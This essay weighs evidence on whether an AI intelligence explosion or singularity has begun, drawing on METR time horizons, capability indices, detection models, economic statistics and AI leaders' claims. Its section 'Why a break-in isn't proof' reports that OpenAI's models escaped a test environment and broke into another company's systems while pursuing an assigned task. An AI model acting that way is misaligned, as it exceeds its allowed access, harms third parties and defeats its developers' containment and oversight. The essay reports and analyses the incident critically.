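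When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

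Part of that difference may come from the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend since 2023 with a larger set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. That raises yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold without any change in the models. The two estimates have wide, overlapping margins of error, so chance could also explain some of the change.

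### The longest tasks set the limit

METR needs plenty of tasks that a model can't do in order to find the point where the model fails half the time, and it has often run short of them. The January set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. By May, it was warning that any horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, which was only two months older. But the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans almost four doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the January rate. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

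METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks, but this can't solve the problem for long. Timing a person on a year-long task takes a year, and at the current pace the best horizon would double more than three times while METR waited. METR can estimate the times instead, as it already does for some tasks, but the figures then depend on the estimators' judgement.

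The update also added tasks that need judgement, and models did much worse on those. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So even if a model can do one of METR's main tasks that takes a person a working week, that doesn't mean it can do a week of a researcher's job.

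Time horizons vary widely, even among tasks with clear answers. METR (2026) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved using a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks, partly because the models' vision was poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's benchmark with the work that researchers give to AI. He uses the stricter 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. From the companies' own data, he estimates that this horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Forecasts that extend METR's chart give horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Some of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task, while an expert who already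 knows a project can be up to ten times faster.

If the benchmark exaggerated every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would still be correct. A 33-fold exaggeration would only mean that real work was about five doublings, or 18 months, behind the benchmark. Naam's more serious objection is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts did. But this evidence covers only a few months at one company, and the researchers may have given the models harder tasks as they improved.

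### Could the time horizon go to infinity?

A model could have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely intelligent. If it has a 1% chance of ruining a task in each hour of work, it will finish 69-hour tasks about half the time, so its time horizon is about 69 hours. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the horizon rises to about 693 hours. If the model never ruins a task, or always notices and repairs the damage, its horizon is infinite.

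*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* says many people expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially for this kind of reason. A system that can plan and correct its errors well enough to finish a task lasting weeks should also manage one lasting months. Such growth would be weak evidence that AI was improving itself, since better error correction could produce the same curve.

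Ord points out that a system with an infinite horizon could still be poor at learning from few examples, remembering what it learned on the job or having original ideas. Another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. He therefore thinks METR's horizon is probably the wrong tool for detecting a finite-time singularity. It is more useful for showing whether AI can take over longer pieces of research, which is one requirement for an intelligence explosion.

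### Do the indices show acceleration?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks in one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a closely related index of mathematical ability. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, so this is a logarithmic scale like Elo. A straight line on it could equally be exponential growth.

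On this scale, progress has sped up at least once. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Both changes came around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether that was a single change of pace or the start of a continuing acceleration. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and compared how well they predicted the performance of later models. For Epoch AI's main index, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep accelerating fitted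 almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't rule out either explanation.

A fourth measure, from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't trained them for. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

The same method could also help test Vinge's claim that the future would become unpredictable. If every curve began to predict the next six months much worse than before, something would have changed that we couldn't have foreseen from past data. But this would be evidence only about forecasts of test scores. Broad predictions, such as that AI would keep getting better at mathematics, might still come true.

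The evidence for a second, more recent acceleration comes mainly from inside Anthropic, where METR found that the company's own index had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Outsiders would have struggled to see the acceleration, since someone who looked only at released models could argue, according to thezvi, that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

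The choice of tests also matters. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and more tasks that agents do alone, while difficult mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's index for signs of a feedback loop, because the skills it emphasizes matter more to AI research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

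Even a perfect measurement of faster progress wouldn't prove that an explosion had begun. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI has to provide more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort despite limited chips, and the extra effort has to produce better AI. After METR's findings, he thought the first stage was much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, because a shortage of chips could still slow research later.

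Davidson also argues that if something other than AI caused the speed-up, such as a better training method, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which makes the third stage look stronger. This argument holds only if research effort didn't rise for some other reason. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

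### How soon could a perfect observer tell?

Li and colleagues worked out how long it would take to detect an explosion under nearly ideal conditions. In their model, ideas arrive at random. An observer sees each idea immediately, knows the initial rate of arrival and knows exactly how much each idea would speed up the next in an explosion. After a fixed number of ideas, the observer must decide whether the average rate is constant, which gives ordinary exponential growth, or rising, which leads to infinity in the model. The chance of a wrong answer must be at most 5%, whichever is true.

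The table shows how many ideas that takes and, if an explosion is under way, how much time remains before the model reaches infinity.

| Effect of each idea | Ideas needed | Average time to decision | Average time left | 90% range for time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves AI by 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| Improves AI by 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
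| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| Makes it ten times better | 5 | 24.9 months | About 9 days | 2 to 19 days |

These figures illustrate a model and aren't forecasts. They depend on the assumptions that software efficiency initially doubles about every 4.5 months and that the returns ratio is well above 1.

An idea that improves AI by 1% makes the next idea arrive only about 0.4% sooner on average, a change small enough for chance to hide easily. But these ideas start out about 70 times as frequent as doublings, so the evidence builds up faster. By the time the observer decides, 130 small ideas have made software 3.6 times as efficient and research about two-thirds faster. If progress comes in doublings instead, the observer decides after nine of them, when software is 512 times as efficient and research is more than 11 times as fast, which would be obvious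 without a statistical test.

Real observers would do worse. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that observers who didn't know how often ideas arrived at the start would need to see about 1.6 times as many ideas. If observers didn't know how much each idea speeds up the next, no fixed number would always be enough, because the speedup could be too small to detect. The calculation also assumes that the acceleration begins with the first idea. Someone watching for a change that could start at any time, and testing again after each new idea, would need stricter rules to avoid false alarms.

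It's also unclear what counts as one idea. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. An observer could have counted 722 ideas, 719, 372 or just a handful of important ones.

We would also have to detect a singularity early enough to respond. Li and colleagues calculate how early for the version where each idea doubles software efficiency. For a 95% chance of being ready in time, a response that takes a year would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. Their illustration starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too short for that chance.

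Li and colleagues assume an observer who knows that one of two equations is true. Ord's more fundamental objection is that the returns to research could change later. An explosion could run out of improvements next year, or progress that now looks steady could speed up after some discovery, and the data up to today would look the same whether or not the change was coming. Measured returns above 1 are therefore evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, and returns below 1 can't rule one out. Close to that threshold, the outcome depends on tiny differences that measurements of AI are much too rough to detect.

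Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and for later training on tasks that a computer can mark. Tracking these times is the most direct way to look for a finite-time singularity, since one can't happen unless generation times shrink towards zero.

### Looking for a singularity in the economy

The economist William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in 2018, looked for signs of a singularity in national statistics instead. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he divided the economy's inputs into information capital, such as computers and software, and everything else. The key question is whether cheap computing can replace the other inputs. If the price of computing halves and companies respond by buying 2.4 times as much, they spend about 20% more on it. Computing then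 becomes a larger part of the economy as it gets cheaper, and its rapid improvement raises overall growth. If they buy only 1.4 times as much, they spend about 30% less, and computing matters less and less, however much it improves.

Several things should happen if the economy is on the first path.

| Sign of a singularity | What it requires | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers' spending | A growing share goes on goods whose prices fall quickly. | No |
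| Productivity | Output per hour grows faster and faster. | No |
| Capital's share of income | It rises towards 100%. | Yes, but slowly |
| Capital compared with output | The stock of capital grows faster than output, and the gap widens. | No |
| Information capital | It becomes a growing share of all capital. | Yes, but slowly |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Even the two trends moving toward one were so slow that they would take many decades to produce it. In his model, wages would rise very fast during a singularity, but total income would rise even faster, so workers' share of it would shrink.

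Outside farming, American output per hour has grown by an average of about 2.1% a year since the late 1940s, a rate that doubles it in 33 years. During a singularity, the growth rate would be far higher and still rising.

Workers' share of income looks more like what Nordhaus's model predicts, since it has drifted down for decades. But the decline began long before language models existed. The rest of income goes partly to owners of capital, but it also includes some taxes, the earnings of self-employed people and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. AI chips lose their value quickly, so buying more of them adds to that replacement cost.

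The economy has probably changed most in information capital since Nordhaus wrote, because companies now spend so much on AI chips and data centres. But construction adds to output whether or not anybody uses the finished building, so a boom in data centres isn't evidence that AI has made the economy more productive.

Nordhaus's tests could detect accelerating change in Kurzweil's sense if it spread through the whole economy, but they would be a poor way to detect an intelligence explosion inside a few companies as it happened. In Li and colleagues' smooth example, software reaches infinity after 16.7 months. Statisticians would publish only about five quarterly output figures in that time, and would later revise them. They also value goods at their prices when they measure output, so if AI made some kinds of work almost free, that work would count for very little in the total, however much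 of it machines did.

### Would perplexity be a better yardstick?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and its perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean (a type of average) of the probabilities it gave the words that actually came next. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a random guess among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

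Perplexity needs no human timings or graders, and it gives a precise number from a large amount of text. Researchers also can't run out of hard questions, as they can with a benchmark. But perplexity doesn't correspond well to human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did, so by this measure machines passed us before ChatGPT was released.

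Perplexity also can't fall forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If the best possible score on some text were 5, a model could improve from 6 to 5.5 and then to 5.25. The score would seem to level off, even though the gap to the best score had halved each time. As with chess, how fast AI seemed to be improving would depend on the choice of scale, here the score or the remaining gap. Nobody knows the best possible score, which we would need to calculate the gap.

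Perplexity would also fail to reflect much of what makes models capable. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models arrived as developers were using more reinforcement learning and more computing power to run each model, and neither has to improve a model's predictions of text. Perplexity could fall steadily while models became much better at research, so it would be a poor way to detect an intelligence explosion.

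Companies could also game perplexity if governments used it to limit how capable models may become. To stay within the limit, a company could make its model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text but no worse at programming, or rely more on reinforcement learning. Progress measured by perplexity might then appear to slow while models' abilities grew as fast as before.

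## Has the singularity already begun, as some AI leaders say?

Nobody has shown that an intelligence explosion has begun. But most of the AI leaders who say the singularity is here seem to mean something weaker, and some of what they say is true. They disagree about when it started. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the takeoff was under way. The founders of the payments company Stripe date the singularity to 1 January 2026, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thinks we have only reached its foothills.

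### Altman's smooth curve

Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He offered modest evidence, mentioning scientists who said AI had made them two or three times as productive and calling AI's help in building better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He added that this wasn't the same as a system updating its own code without people.

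Altman can't have believed that we had crossed the event horizon in Vinge's sense, the point past which forecasts fail, because he went on to make forecasts. He expected AI to start producing new insights in 2026 and thought robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. He also wrote that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. His forecast for 2026 has already come true in mathematics, so the future stayed at least partly predictable.

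An event horizon is also a point of no return. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom says that someone falling into a black hole would glide over the horizon while everything still seemed the same. On that reading, the fact that daily life seems normal isn't evidence either way, and Altman's claim is true if people can no longer stop or redirect AI. But Altman doesn't seem to believe they have lost that control either. The newsletter Telling the Future reports that he and Elon Musk both endorsed a 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the pace of AI progress. The proposal would be pointless if nobody could control that pace.

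Altman went further on the *Relentless* podcast of 25 July 2026. He turned to the singularity about 17 minutes in, according to Küstür (2026) in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. "This is the moment." But The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he also described AI as advancing along an exponential curve with no single tipping point.

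These two statements are hard to reconcile. In his essay, Altman wrote that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although it is "one smooth curve". Every point on an exponential curve looks this way. If AI improves tenfold a year, next year's AI will be ten times as good as this year's, whether this year is 2016 or 2026. So the curve alone can't show that the singularity is happening now and wasn't ten years ago. Altman's view is closest to Kurzweil's accelerating change, and supporting it requires evidence that the pace of progress is rising well beyond AI companies.

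Some of Altman's critics worry more about the word "gentle". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi accepts much of Altman's essay but accuses him of trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be.

### Foothills, science and start-ups

Hassabis closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." A few hours later he told Semafor that, as he interprets the word, it "means the era that we're in". If the singularity is the present era, it has begun by definition. But "foothills" suggests that it is still ahead, and Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that Hassabis described today's AI agents as a dress rehearsal. He seems to mean that we are in the run-up to AGI, which is the most cautious of these claims and can only be checked later.

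Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more definite. In October 2026, he gave a lecture to finance officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), he said that "convincing evidence" had appeared that year and that "the singularity is here". Kahn (2026) explains in *Welcome to the singularity* that by the singularity, Clark meant the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. Clark credited that definition to Vinge, but it is much milder than Vinge's description of a point where "our models must be discarded".

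Clark has a good case in mathematics. Kahn reports that people may need months or even years to work through the proofs that OpenAI released in October. But Clark told the officials that science as a whole would speed up "in the coming years", so even he puts most of the acceleration in the future.

His economic figures are also less explosive than they sound. Anthropic's economists had modelled an extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. Growth of roughly 9% a year would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is less than half the 19% a year needed to double output in four years, the milestone in Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

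Clark probably wasn't claiming that Good's intelligence explosion had started. In May, he had put the chance that an AI would train a more powerful successor with no human involved at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Unless his view had changed a lot by October, he still thought this might not happen for years.

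Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison, used the word in an economic sense. In August 2026, they told investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st", though they called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Kahn reports the figures behind their claim. More than twice as many companies were incorporating through Stripe as before, and new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, the biggest jump ever. The median new customer of 2026 was also earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage.

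The revenue figure is the most impressive, because it suggests that the new businesses aren't just empty shells. But Stripe's customers are an unusual sample. The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* notes that Stripe serves 88% of the companies on a *Forbes* list of 50 leading AI firms. An analysis of American census data that Kahn cites found 20% more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger companies stayed roughly flat. All this could be a one-time rise to a higher level of activity, whereas accelerating change would require the growth rate to keep rising.

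### Has superintelligence arrived?

Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has announced the singularity at least three times in 2026. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that he did so in January and again in July, when he wrote that "AI is already superhuman at many things". That is true, but it is weak evidence that the singularity has begun, since pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century.

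His third announcement came on 22 November, two days after the release of the Riemann proof. "Undeniable superintelligence has arrived. Welcome to the singularity," he wrote on X, in reply to a post about the Riemann hypothesis. El Cronista (2026) points out that he didn't name the model or offer specific evidence. Musk seems to use "singularity" to mean just the emergence of superintelligence, one of the senses on Sandberg's list. But a superintelligence has to far exceed people in virtually all domains. The proof was an astonishing result in only one, and the leading models still fall short at ordinary office work.

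Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, answered Musk within hours. He wrote that he had just learned we have superintelligence, although we still don't have cars that can drive themselves everywhere and in all conditions. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that robots can't match what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

LeCun's reply to Musk is fair, because driving and handling objects are among the things people do. The 20-hour figure somewhat overstates how quickly a teenager learns to drive, since it leaves out 17 years of learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. An intelligence explosion could still begin with software that writes excellent AI research but can't drive, so LeCun's examples don't count against one.

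| Who | What the claim seems to mean | What would make it true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Change is accelerating, with no sudden break | The pace keeps rising across society until it transforms human life for good | AI is improving faster, but most of daily life has changed little |
| Hassabis | The run-up to AGI has started | AGI arrives, and today's agents turn out to have been an early form of it | Too early to tell |
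| Clark | AI is speeding up science beyond what people can follow | Many sciences produce sound results faster than experts can absorb them | Strong in mathematics, weaker elsewhere |
| The Collisons | The economy has changed course | Growth in output keeps rising for years | More new firms, many with one person |
| Musk | Superintelligence exists | One system far exceeds the best people at nearly everything | Superhuman at some tasks, unreliable at ordinary office work |

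None of these tests requires machines to design better machines in an escalating loop. Evidence that Clark or the Collisons were right would therefore not be enough to show that an intelligence explosion had begun.

### Frozen models

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney wrote the most detailed reply to Altman, *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026). They say a singularity requires both a system that repeatedly improves itself and machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence. They think today's AI meets neither condition.

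On the first, they point out that a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed once training ends, so the model is the same after completing a difficult task as it was before. Making it smarter takes another training run, with data that people have selected, tens of thousands of chips and a lot of energy. AI can help by generating training data or writing code, but people start each training run.

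They are right about how the models work, but Good's argument requires a machine to design a better machine, not to change itself. A company could use each model to develop the next, leave each one unchanged after training, and still set off an intelligence explosion.

Their point about people is stronger. Axios agrees that humans still select research goals, validate results and oversee the computing that training needs. As long as that takes weeks of human work, the loop can't run much faster than people do. But if a person only pressed "start" and AI did the rest, Riemer and Peter could still call the loop human-initiated, although the person would hardly slow it down. The share of work between one model and the next that needs people matters more, and at Anthropic that share has been falling.

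Riemer and Peter's second condition is a bigger problem for their argument. They argue that there is no "single ladder" that humans and machines are both climbing, so asking which is more intelligent "does not compute". The uneven scores of current models support this. But if the question has no answer, machines could never meet the condition, however capable they became, and we would learn little about AI in 2026 from Riemer and Peter's "no". Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion avoids this problem because it requires only one ability that improves itself, such as programming.

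Bostrom's position is between theirs and Altman's. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thinks current AI lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. He compares using it to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This limitation would hinder research projects that last months, though a successor trained on records of earlier work could recover some of what its predecessor couldn't retain.

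### Why a break-in isn't proof

Altman's podcast appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, and some people took this as a sign of the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked Brian Jackson of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group about that. Jackson agreed that escaping human control would be part of a singularity, but he said the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The models were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

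Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blames incompetence, arguing in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that the test environment wasn't properly sealed.

Misbehaviour by an AI agent isn't evidence of an intelligence explosion, because it doesn't show that one improvement in AI is leading to the next. An agent could break every rule its developers set while AI research moved no faster than before. An explosion could also happen among machines that obeyed people completely, as Good hoped it would. Jackson's test therefore measures loss of control, and an obedient superintelligence would never pass it. Break-ins do show that people can't reliably contain existing AI systems, which would matter a great deal if an explosion began.

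### Who gains from the claim?

Most of the people who announce the singularity have money at stake. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* notes that OpenAI was preparing to go public when Altman spoke. Anthropic was doing the same when Clark spoke. Hassabis made his remark at the end of a two-hour product show, after his colleagues had "debated it back and forth". The Collisons sent their letter as Stripe confirmed it was buying an AI company, reportedly for more than $7 billion. Investors who believe AI is about to transform everything will pay more for these companies.

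That is a reason to want evidence, but it doesn't make the claims false. People's interests also don't reliably predict what they say. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", although he said in March that he believed AGI had effectively been achieved. Musk's November post praised a competitor's work. Amodei has as much to gain as Clark, but prefers to talk about "the AI exponential". Some critics also have an interest, since Riemer and Peter's article also appears on a University of Sydney site that offers to develop training courses for companies.

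The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained in a Substack post quoted by The Week that none of the chief executives had defined the term. Definitions would help, but they wouldn't end the argument. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) interviewed two South African experts who agreed on the test for a singularity but reached different verdicts. Similarly, Altman, Riemer and Peter all accept that AI helps to build better AI and that people still take part. Altman calls this the larval stage of self-improvement, while Riemer and Peter say it doesn't count.

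Clark's forecast is easier to check than any of these declarations, because we will know by the end of 2028 whether an AI has trained a more capable successor without people. One such success would prove that this is possible, but not that the improvements would keep speeding up.
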